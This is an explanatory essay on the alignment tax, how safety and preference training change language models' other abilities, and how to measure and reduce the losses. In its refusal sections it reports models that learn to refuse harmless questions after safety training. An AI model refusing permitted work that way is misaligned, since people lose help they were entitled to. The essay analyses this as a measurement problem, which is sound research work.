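An even rate of error can also look like damage to only some abilities, because some tasks need more steps than others. If every step has a 1% chance of going wrong, and one mistake spoils the answer, 95% of five-step solutions will be correct but only 61% of fifty-step solutions. Scores in competition mathematics would then fall much further than scores in general knowledge, even though training had damaged every step equally.

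This could explain the gap between AIME24 and MATH500. After training with DirectRefusal, the model kept 53% of its original MATH500 score. If an AIME24 solution has twice as many steps, an equal error rate per step would leave 0.53², or 28%, of the original AIME24 score. That predicts a score of 11%, and the actual score was 13%. The calculation is rough because a reasoning model can notice and correct mistakes.

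Comparing tasks of similar length removes part of the problem. A more direct control would be to change the model's weights at random. The tester measures how far safety training moved the weights in each layer, then moves the original weights equally far in several random directions and repeats the tests. Suppose safety training lowers the mathematics score by ten points and the knowledge score by two. If the random changes cause about the same losses, mathematics is more sensitive to changes in the weights generally. If they lower both scores by similar amounts, the loss from safety training is selective.

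Random changes to the weights as large as those from safety training may hardly affect the scores, because a model has billions of weights and a random direction is unlikely to match one that affects a particular ability. If so, the tester can enlarge the random changes until the average score has fallen as far as it did after safety training, and then compare the scores task by task.

### Following instructions suffers more than knowledge

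In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of a selective loss. They trained two instruction-tuned models on 10,000 examples from a safety dataset, using SFT followed by DPO. Before and after training, they tested the models on benchmarks including IFEval, which measures whether answers follow instructions such as a word limit, and SimpleQA, which consists of short questions about obscure facts.

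| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | e | Qwen2.5-7B | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 71.1% → 69.0% | 4% | 73.5% → 72.1% | 3% |
| IFEval | 67.3% → 43.3% | 36% | 64.3% → 51.9% | 19% |
| SimpleQA | 1.9% → 0.3% | 85% | 3.3% → 0.5% | 84% |

If Llama had lost ability on IFEval at the same rate as on MMLU, it would have scored about 64%. It scored 21 points lower, and the standard error on IFEval's 541 prompts is about two points. The number of steps is unlikely to explain the gap. An IFEval prompt contains up to three instructions, and three chances to fail at MMLU's rate would give an e of 13%, while the observed e is 36%. But an instruction such as "use no commas" applies to every sentence, so three may be too low a count.

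Both models lost more on IFEval than on MMLU, but the more damaging training method differed between them. DPO alone lowered Llama's IFEval score to 41.2%, and SFT alone lowered it to 57.1%. In Qwen, SFT alone lowered the score to 57.3%, while DPO alone lowered it by only one point.

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, found an even sharper contrast. The study used DPO with an added SFT term to improve how a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model handles company filings, and repeated the training with eight seeds. It involved no safety training or human raters, but it shows how uneven the side effects of preference training can be. After training, accuracy fell by 0.55 points at extracting details from a filing, 3.52 points at writing a structured command, and 30 points at sorting requests into five categories.

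Sorting declined the most with every seed. Even if the model had started at 100%, a fall of 30 points on a five-option task would require a rate e of at least 37.5%. That rate would also have removed over a third of the correct answers on the other two tasks.

The preference data may explain the pattern. In about two-thirds of the pairs, the preferred answer was a long analysis and the rejected one was shorter and had lost its figures and dates. Nearly all of the change during training came from making the rejected answers less probable. A sorting task requires only a label, which is very different from a long analysis. Yuan notes this match but does not claim that it caused the pattern, because three tasks are too few to show that.

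Yuan also tested whether an ability had survived, which a non-significant drop cannot show. If a score falls by three points with a margin of error of six, the true change could be zero or a loss of nine. Yuan decided beforehand that an ability would count as preserved only if the 90% confidence interval for its change lay entirely within five points of zero, both across seeds and across test questions. Extraction met this criterion. The structured commands lost less than five points on average but failed because the interval across questions was too wide. Showing that training spares some abilities requires a test like this as well as evidence that others fell.

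### Answers lost and answers gained

An average score can hide losses, because new correct answers make up for lost ones. Harmon and colleagues therefore compared models question by question. They counted a loss when a model answered a question correctly before training and wrongly afterwards, and a gain when the reverse happened.

They then subtracted the changes expected from guessing. Suppose that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options, and let a and a′ be its accuracy before and after. Lucky guesses before training make up (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the questions, so

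losses by chance = (1 − a)(1 − a′) / (k − 1)

Harmon and colleagues illustrate this with a fall from 80% to 70% on four-option questions, where the model starts getting 10% of the questions wrong and gains no new correct answers. They say about 6% remains after the correction, but their formula gives chance losses of 0.2 × 0.3 / 3, or 2%, which leaves 8%.

The formula for gains by chance is identical, so the correction leaves the difference between gains and losses unchanged, unless it would push one of them below zero. These are the corrected figures for two models, each compared with its base model:

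| Category | Qwen2.5-7B: lost | Gained | Llama-3.1-8B: lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 16.5% | 5.2% | 25.3% | 3.9% |
| Knowledge | 15.0% | 7.5% | 20.6% | 10.8% |
| Language | 9.2% | 8.3% | 10.4% | 8.9% |
| Science and technology | 5.4% | 11.9% | 5.9% | 15.1% |
| Mathematics | 4.2% | 19.0% | 7.3% | 19.3% |
| All categories | 8.2% | 11.0% | 10.8% | 11.4% |

Both models improved overall, so the total alone would show a negative tax. But both did worse on culture and knowledge and much better on mathematics. The same pattern appears in models from two developers, and Qwen's 32-billion-parameter version also lost 15% of its answers on culture and gained 3%. An even loss across subjects could produce this pattern only if there were also gains that favoured some subjects.

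The tests cover less than their category names suggest. "Culture" consists of two tasks, judging whether sentences about sport are plausible and recommending films. "Knowledge" includes counting objects and understanding short stories as well as recalling facts. These results are therefore poor evidence that post-training erases cultural knowledge in general.

The base models also saw solved examples in their prompts, while the trained models were told to reason step by step. On MMLU, which supplies most of the mathematics questions, the base models' examples contained no reasoning, so part of the trained models' gain in mathematics may come from the difference in prompts. The training included every step between a base model and its released version, so the losses may have come from something other than safety training or human feedback.

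### Run the same model twice

Sampling alone can make answers appear lost or gained, just as it can make a model's position on a neutral question appear to shift. Harmon and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, two runs would show 16% of answers lost and 16% gained. With four options, correcting for guessing removes only 1.3 points from each figure, so 14.7% of answers would still look forgotten even though the model had not changed.

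The remedy is to run the original model twice and count how many answers change. Only losses beyond that number are evidence that training changed the model. Harmon and colleagues come close to this control in another comparison, which tests INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that further reinforcement learning seems to have barely changed. It lost 1.3% of its answers and gained 1.4%, so sampling probably changes few of that model's answers. Sampling may change more answers in smaller models. A 7-billion-parameter model lost 7.7% and gained 9.1% after training on a small set of reasoning examples, and a second run of the original would show how much of that was due to sampling.

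Sampling adds about equally to losses and gains, so it can't explain why one is much larger than the other. Llama's 25.3% loss and 3.9% gain on culture are together much better evidence of a direction than the 25.3% loss would be alone.

### Refusals and wrong answers

Safety training teaches models to refuse, and a model may extend the habit to harmless questions. Most tests mark a refusal as wrong, so an unwilling model looks like an ignorant one. If r is the share of questions it refuses,

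score = (1 − r) × accuracy on the questions it answers

Suppose a model scores 80% in both history and biology, and safety training makes it refuse 30% of the biology questions because they mention viruses or toxins. If it answers the rest as well as before, its biology score drops to 56% and its history score stays at 80%. It would look as if the model had lost only biology knowledge, although it still knows as much as it did.

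Reporting accuracy only on answered questions can mislead too, because the model may refuse the harder ones. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right before training. After training, it refuses 20 and gets 66 of the other 80 right, so its reported accuracy rises from 80% to 82.5%. If the original model got 70 of those same 80 right, the trained model actually gets four fewer right. The two models should be compared on the questions that both answer.

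SimpleQA's graders mark each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Llama's score fell from 1.9% to 0.3%, which could mean that the model forgot obscure facts or that it learned to decline when unsure. Learning to decline would be an improvement if the model also declined more of the questions it used to get wrong.

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) used 28 existing tests to score separately what a model can do, what it is willing to do and how reliably it follows a required format. To measure willingness, they counted how often a model refused harmless mathematics questions as well as dangerous requests. They applied these tests to seven instruction-tuned models after further training on legal or medical data.

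One 80-billion-parameter Qwen model hardly changed on the usual tests after legal training, gaining 0.4% on a harder version of MMLU and 0.7% on IFEval, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%. Across all the models, fine-tuning on example answers caused the largest losses. DPO, which trains on comparisons, caused smaller losses, and when it followed fine-tuning it recovered some of what had been lost. Training on comparisons was not always the most damaging stage in the experiments on variety either.

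### Why one update can help and hurt

Sun and colleagues offer a simple account of how a selective loss could arise. Each training step moves the model's weights against the gradient of the safety loss, the direction in which that loss rises fastest. Every other ability has a loss and a gradient of its own. For a small step of size η, the loss for ability i changes by about

−η × (gradient for ability i · gradient for safety)

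where the dot stands for the inner product, which is positive when two gradients point in similar directions. Take a model with just two weights, a safety gradient of (−3, 4) and a step size of 0.01. An ability with gradient (1, 0) gets worse, because its loss rises by 0.03. An ability with gradient (0, 1) gets better, because its loss falls by 0.04. A single safety update can therefore impose a tax on one ability and give a bonus to another.

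To remove the harmful part of the step, they estimate gradients for a few general abilities, using 100 to 200 examples for each, and subtract the safety gradient's components in those directions. In the example, protecting the first ability leaves a step of (0, 4), which no longer affects that ability. The protection holds only for small steps, so they re-estimate the gradients as training proceeds.

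If losses come from this kind of interference, protecting one ability should not fully protect others. In Qwen2.5-7B, DPO lowered the SimpleQA score from 3.33% to 1.57%. Protecting a gradient computed from truthfulness data kept the score at 3.17%, while protecting one computed from helpfulness data left it at 1.94%. These results support the account fairly well, although Sun and colleagues do not claim that interference causes every loss.

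### How much of the tax can developers avoid?

Lin and colleagues found that the best remedy was also one of the simplest. They averaged the weights of the model before and after RLHF:

new weights = (1 − α) × weights before + α × weights after

Setting α = 0 gives the old model, and α = 1 gives the fully trained one. For a given reward, averaging the two models usually preserved more of the other abilities than stopping training early, penalising changes to the weights or strengthening the KL penalty. It also beat mixing in pretraining text on two of the three kinds of task, but not on reading comprehension. Lin and colleagues suspect that mixing did worse on those two because the added text was too small a sample. There was four times as much of it as RLHF data, but it was only about 0.03% of the original pretraining text, so it probably contained few examples of some abilities.

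Averaging the lower layers improved both the reward and performance on the other tasks. Lin and colleagues therefore developed a version that chooses a separate α for different groups of layers. They found that it also helped after PPO and DPO, and in a larger model, Mistral-7B.

Harmon and colleagues had less success with averaging, which sometimes produced models that repeated words without ever answering. They suggest that they merged too few models or that their models had moved too far apart. Lin and colleagues also merged only two models, so distance is the more likely reason. A modest amount of RLHF leaves a model close to its starting point, while heavy training on code or reasoning can move it much further.

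A developer can also choose the comparisons more carefully. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) sorted human comparisons by how strongly the starting model favoured one answer, measured as the gap in average log-probability per token. They expected pairs with a large gap to do the most harm. If the model already favours the preferred answer, it has little to learn from the pair, and if it strongly favours the rejected one, training has to change its weights a lot.

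Kim and colleagues divided the data into four groups by the size of the gap and ran DPO on each. Average capability fell by 0.08 points in the group with the smallest gaps and by 0.37, 0.52 and 0.84 points in the next three. Agreement with held-out human preferences rose by 3.3 to 4.0 points in all four, so the data that reduced capability least taught the preferences about as well as the rest. Sorting by the difference in length between the two answers gave less regular losses of 0.38, 0.82, 1.77 and 1.35 points. The capability score is an average over knowledge, reasoning, code, mathematics and instruction following, so a small average loss could still include a large loss in one ability.

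Averages can also distort comparisons between remedies. Sun and colleagues report that their method raised Llama's average gain over ten tests from 19.74% to 32.98%. These are averages of relative changes, so a test with a low starting score can dominate them. Llama's SimpleQA score started at 1.90%, then fell to 0.28% with ordinary training and rose to 3.28% with their method. That difference of three percentage points adds 15.8 points to the average gain, more than the 13.24-point gap between the methods. Without SimpleQA, ordinary training would have the higher average.

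Sun and colleagues advise against relying on the average score, and the separate scores are better evidence for their method. With it, IFEval recovered from 43.3% to 57.7%, and scores on the other five tests of general ability were also higher than with ordinary training. Two of the four safety scores rose and two fell. Averaging the weights raised IFEval further, to 62.1%, but lowered the score for resisting harmful requests from 99.9% to 83.3%, compared with 94.5% for Sun and colleagues' method.

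## When a score falls, has the ability gone or has the way of answering changed?

Many people concluded from one test result that GPT-4 was getting worse at mathematics. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, tested how well the model's March and June versions could tell whether numbers are prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the March version labelled 97.6% of 500 numbers correctly and the June version 2.4%.

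All 500 numbers were prime, which Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected to in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an article in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", while GPT-3.5 had switched the other way. If a test contains only primes, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "composite" scores 0%, although neither can tell primes from composites. The 2.4% score was also a reason to doubt that the ability had gone, because a model that had lost it and was guessing evenly would have been right about half the time.

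Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but found no evidence that it had lost capability. They also called all the versions equally bad at the task, which probably goes too far. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou added composite numbers to the test, the March version got 84% right, which it could not have done by always answering "prime". They also read its reasoning on eight numbers and found it mostly sound, with the right conclusion in seven cases. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of composites, since some are easy to spot. For instance, the March version correctly rejected 16,450, which is divisible by ten.

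The cause of the switch is unknown. Narayanan and Kapoor guess that fine-tuning exposed one version to more questions about primes and the other to more about composites. Willison (2023), a programmer, complained that OpenAI was changing its models without documenting the changes. The episode shows how a test can mislead, but because the cause is unknown, it is not evidence about human feedback.

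### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates two things that an accuracy score mixes together: how well a judge tells two classes apart, and how ready the judge is to give one answer over the other. It assumes that every number gives the judge some amount of evidence for "prime", and that the judge answers "prime" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Let H be the share of primes that the judge calls prime (the hit rate) and F the share of composites that the judge calls prime (the false-alarm rate). Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply the standard formulas to language models:

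d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is 1 and z(97.7%) is 2. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average evidence for primes and for composites, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is positive if the judge is biased against answering "prime" and negative if it is biased toward that answer. Both formulas assume that the evidence varies equally within the two classes.

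Suppose that an update changes only a model's threshold:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Primes called prime (H) | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Composites called prime (F) | 84.1% | 0.13% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Criterion (c) | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| Accuracy on primes only | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Accuracy on an even mix | 56.8% | 51.1% |

Accuracy on primes falls by 95 points, although the model separates primes from composites as well as before. Accuracy on an equal mix of the two falls by only 6 points, but this measure understates how well both versions can tell them apart. The model would get 69% right if its threshold were halfway between the two classes.

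GPT-4's real figures leave its sensitivity in June uncertain. If half the numbers in the mixed test were prime and the March version still recognised 97.6% of them, it must have classified about 70% of the composites correctly, which gives a d′ of about 2.5. If the June version still recognised only 2.4% of primes, it could have scored at most about 51% on the same mix. With a hit rate of 2.4%, a model with a d′ of 1 would call one composite in 700 prime and a model with a d′ of 2.5 about one in 260,000, so a test with 500 composites can't distinguish them. To measure the sensitivity of a model that gives nearly the same answer every time, a tester has to look at the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

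Dong and colleagues report a similar case. On a test of when to use a software tool, Gemma-2-9B and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64) but made opposite errors. Gemma rarely used the tool, even when it should have, while Phi used it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

The researchers could also move the criterion deliberately. Adding a fixed pattern to a Mistral model's internal activity raised its rate of tool use from 37% to 55%. They then trained four models to imitate copies of themselves altered in this way. This built the shift into the weights without significantly changing sensitivity. Training can therefore raise or lower a score mainly by changing how readily a model gives one answer.

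### Why a shifted criterion cannot push sensitivity below zero

Lowering the threshold raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. As long as primes give more evidence for "prime" than composites do, and the evidence varies equally within each class, the hit rate exceeds the false-alarm rate at every threshold and d′ is positive. A negative d′ means that composites give the model more evidence for "prime" than primes do, and changing the threshold cannot cause that.

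If the evidence varies more in one class than in the other, the formula can give a negative value at an extreme threshold even when the evidence is ordered correctly on average. A measure that uses every threshold at once avoids this. Draw one prime and one composite at random, and let AUC be the probability that the model gives the prime the higher score. Then

d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

An AUC of 0.5 gives a d′ of 0, and an AUC of 0.4 gives −0.36. Adding the same amount to every score makes the model output "prime" more often but doesn't change which of two numbers scores higher, so the AUC stays the same. Apart from sampling error, a d′ below zero therefore means the model tends to score non-primes higher than primes.

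### What a model represents and what it answers

In *Represented but misread*, a single-author preprint, Laubrock (2026) used this version of d′ to study whether post-training changes what a model represents or how it turns that into an answer. The study compared six open base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. The main task was to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. Laubrock asked each model for a one-word answer and recorded how much more probable "AI" was than "human" as the answer.

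To find out what the models represented, Laubrock trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activity. The probes separated the two kinds of text well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. But a classifier that only counted words did at least as well, so the probes may have picked up ordinary differences in vocabulary rather than any representation of who wrote the texts.

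The models made little use of this information in their answers. On the same plain prompt, d′ was lower after post-training in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the average change across the six model families was −0.34 (95% interval −0.56 to −0.11). But the base models had little sensitivity to lose, since their average d′ was only 0.09. After post-training, the average was −0.25. Given one AI text and one human text, a model with these average values would score the AI text as more AI-like about 52% of the time before post-training and 43% after.

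Accuracy would have been a poor measure of this change because in 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, much as GPT-4 had with primes.

Scores fell on average, though results varied. Across the original prompt and two other wordings, the average change was −0.29, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline under all three. With the original prompt, the average decline was 0.10 or less in two of the six families. Each family also has only one training history, so the study can't show whether repeating a developer's post-training would give the same result.

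A negative d′ can come from relying on the wrong cues, rather than from telling the texts apart correctly and reversing the answer. Most post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives in the chats as signs of AI writing, but the AI-written messages used more verbs. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI text. Cues also differ between kinds of text. In the Gemma and Qwen models, a probe trained on the newspaper segments put the chats in the wrong order. A model that applies one rule everywhere can therefore score above chance on one collection and below it on another.

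Post-training also changed how the models used prior information. Laubrock told them in one prompt that 20% of the texts came from an AI, and in another that 80% did. If a judge accepts these figures, its log-odds of "AI" should rise by ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = 2.77 from the first prompt to the second. They rose by 0.18 to 1.40 in the base models and by 3.67 to 10.93 in five of the six post-trained models. Part of the larger rise occurred because post-trained models gave more extreme probabilities in general.

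### When post-training repairs the answer

Laubrock couldn't share the German texts because of privacy and copyright, so other researchers can't check the main result directly. The study therefore includes a second task with public data, which is to judge whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true. Probes separated true from false statements almost perfectly in every model, before and after post-training. The highest d′ the test could register was 4.54.

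| Model | Answers, base model (d′) | Answers after post-training (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 |

Post-training greatly improved the answers of the four models that had done badly. In the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, a probe trained on ordinary statements ranked negated ones in the wrong order, as if it responded to whether a city and a country belong together but not to the word "not". The Gemma figures are less certain because the base versions rarely gave either of the requested answers.

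The probe could extract the right answer from the Apertus base model, even though the model's answers alone would have suggested that it couldn't handle negation. This fits the view that post-training mostly changes how a model expresses information it already has, although a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

### Where the change arose

The developers of three of the base models had released checkpoints after each training stage, and these show that most of the changes occurred during SFT. On the textbook summaries, OLMo 2's d′ fell from −0.12 to −0.50 during SFT and was −0.44 at the end of post-training. Apertus's d′ fell from 0.43 to −0.04 during SFT and then stayed near zero. OLMo 3 Instruct was an exception, since its d′ on the chats fell from −0.09 to −0.30 during DPO. Because SFT trains a model to imitate example answers, the study is mainly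 evidence about that kind of training, and only slightly about training on preferences.

Laubrock then looked for the change inside OLMo 2 and Apertus. A language model processes a prompt in layers, and each layer computes an internal state for every token. Laubrock ran one checkpoint on a prompt, saved its states at certain tokens, and put them into the other checkpoint at the same place. If the second checkpoint answers like the first, those states carry the difference between the two.

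At layer 16 of 32, swapping the base and SFT models' states at the question and answer cue after the text transferred nearly the whole difference in authorship judgments, while swapping them at the text had almost no effect. In Apertus, giving the SFT model the base model's states at the question and answer cue raised its d′ from −0.04 to 0.41, compared with 0.43 for the base model.

SFT also changed how some models represent the text itself. In the lower layers of Apertus, the states for the text carried roughly a quarter to a half of the difference. For negated statements in OLMo 2, the states for the statement alone transferred 82% of the improvement at layer 12, so SFT had changed how the model represents a negated statement. In all the models Laubrock examined, the difference had reached the tokens after the text or statement by the middle of the network, but it didn't always start there.

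### Two thousand added labels

To test whether training data can determine the direction of such a change, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations. Laubrock trained other versions on the same conversations plus about 2,000 judgments of whether news articles came from a person or an AI, with labels that were correct, random, or based on the stereotype that formal text comes from an AI. Each version was trained with three seeds, and the table gives the average d′ of their answers.

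| Added judgments | New articles like the training ones | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Stereotyped labels | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |

Training on correct labels made the model much better at judging news and textbook summaries, but worse than chance on chats. Labels without errors can therefore push a model in the wrong direction on another kind of text. A probe trained on news in the base model explains much of this. Its scores for the 300 chats correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, but at only 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels.

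Random labels changed sensitivity little, but the criterion ranged from −1.10 to +2.33 across the three seeds. Because the labels contained no information, the answer each model favoured was a matter of chance.

These experiments show that a small amount of data can set the direction, but they don't explain the original decline. The official SFT version of OLMo 2 had a d′ of about −0.5 on the newspaper segments and the summaries, while Laubrock's version without added judgments stayed close to the base model. The official training used about 940,000 conversations and updated all the weights, so data or methods that the smaller experiment left out could have caused the decline. A search of the official training data found 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true and none to judge who wrote a text. This is consistent with the improvement on one task and the decline on the other,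 but it doesn't prove that the data caused either.

### Can a little retraining bring the ability back?

How easily a score recovers is another way to tell whether a model has lost an ability or only stopped showing it. If a few examples restore a score that took long training to build, most of the ability was probably still there. Researchers call such a loss spurious forgetting.

The test needs a control, because some tasks are easy to learn from scratch. Suppose fine-tuning lowers a model's translation score from 60 to 20, and training on 100 examples brings it back to 55. If the same 100 examples raise a model that never learned the language from 0 to only 3, the first model had kept most of its ability. If they raise it from 0 to 50, the first model may have lost the ability and relearned it from the examples.

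In Laubrock's study, the 2,000 correct labels produced a large improvement. That is weak evidence that the model drew on what it already represented, because a classifier that counts words can also learn to separate AI text from human text with no earlier knowledge. Individual chats provide better evidence. When Laubrock controlled for the scores of a word-counting classifier trained on the same kind of news, the base model's news probe still predicted the fine-tuned models' answers, with a correlation of 0.63. The word-counting classifier added almost nothing to the prediction.

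Putting examples in the prompt is a milder form of the test because it leaves the weights unchanged. In Laubrock's study, sixteen labelled examples raised d′ in most of the models, both base and post-trained, so part of the problem was that the models didn't know which features went with which label. But even with sixteen examples, the post-trained model had a lower d′ than its base model in all five comparisons, so the examples did not undo what post-training had changed.

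### Removing the small changes to the weights

Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, tried to restore lost abilities without retraining. For each of a model's weight matrices, they take the difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning and use singular value decomposition to write it as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. In their account, a few strong patterns contain what the model learned for its new task, and the many weak ones are random residue from training.

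To separate the two, they use a threshold from the theory of random matrices. In a large square matrix of pure noise, no singular value should exceed about 2.5 times the median. The method keeps only patterns whose strength is above about 2.86 times the median, the cut-off that minimises the expected error when a few strong patterns sit in random noise:

repaired weights = original weights + the sum of the patterns above the threshold

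In one matrix of a Llama model, 30 of 3,072 patterns passed.

Abro and Tahir took two post-trained models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and fine-tuned each separately on seven tasks. They tested the resulting 14 models on nine other benchmarks, giving 126 cases. Fine-tuning lowered the score by at least three points in 30 cases, raised it by at least three points in 55, and changed it by less than that in 41. After training on medical questions, Qwen's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 93.0% to 1.1%, while its MMLU score rose from 60% to 76%.

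The repair raised that mathematics score to 81.6%, undoing 88% of the damage. On average over the 30 damaged cases, it undid 81%. It also kept 73% of the improvements on other benchmarks and 97% of the accuracy on the new tasks. Since a simple edit with no new data restored most of the lost score, the model had evidently not lost the ability to solve school mathematics. The model may have stopped reasoning before it answered, because the medical test requires only a choice among four options.

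The edit also reversed most of the change in how often the models refused. After training on one task, Qwen refused 15.6% of harmless prompts, up from 2.8%, and the edit brought this down to 4.0%. After training on another task, Llama refused 75.5% of harmful prompts, down from 88%, and the edit brought this back up to 84%.

### Was the damage noise?

Abro and Tahir's results show that much of the damage was reversible, but they don't show that all of it came from noise. Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning, which halves strong and weak patterns alike, undid 76% of the damage but kept only 56% of the improvements. In the 11 cases with losses of at least ten points, averaging undid at least as much damage as the new method, which removes the weak patterns completely. If all the damage had come from the weak patterns, the new method should have undone more, so some of the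 damage must have come from the strong patterns.

The weak patterns may not be random either. The threshold separates patterns only by strength, and patterns whose strengths look random can still point in non-random directions. For example, many small updates that all discourage long reasoning could be spread over hundreds of weak patterns.

Even truly random changes to the weights can harm some abilities much more than others. If each weight changes by an independent random amount with mean zero and variance σ², the loss on a given ability changes on average by about

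(σ²/2) × total curvature

where the total curvature measures how sharply that loss bends as each weight changes, summed over all the weights. The first-order effects cancel, because a random change is as likely to help as to hurt, but the curvature term doesn't. With σ² = 0.01, an ability with a total curvature of 200 gets worse by 1.0 on average, and one with a total curvature of 20 by only 0.1. If every training run adds different random changes of this size, the sensitive ability will tend to decline in all of them. The changes are noise in the weights, but they produce a directional distortion in the outputs.

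Abro and Tahir used a single seed for each model and task, so their results can't show whether the same scores would fall if the fine-tuning were repeated. They also trained their models on example answers, not human comparisons. To run the test on human feedback, a developer could train several models from the same SFT checkpoint with different seeds and apply the repair to each. The developer could then repeat the random-weight control suggested for safety training to see whether noise in the weights is enough to explain the loss. The random changes should have the same spread of strengths as the weak patterns.
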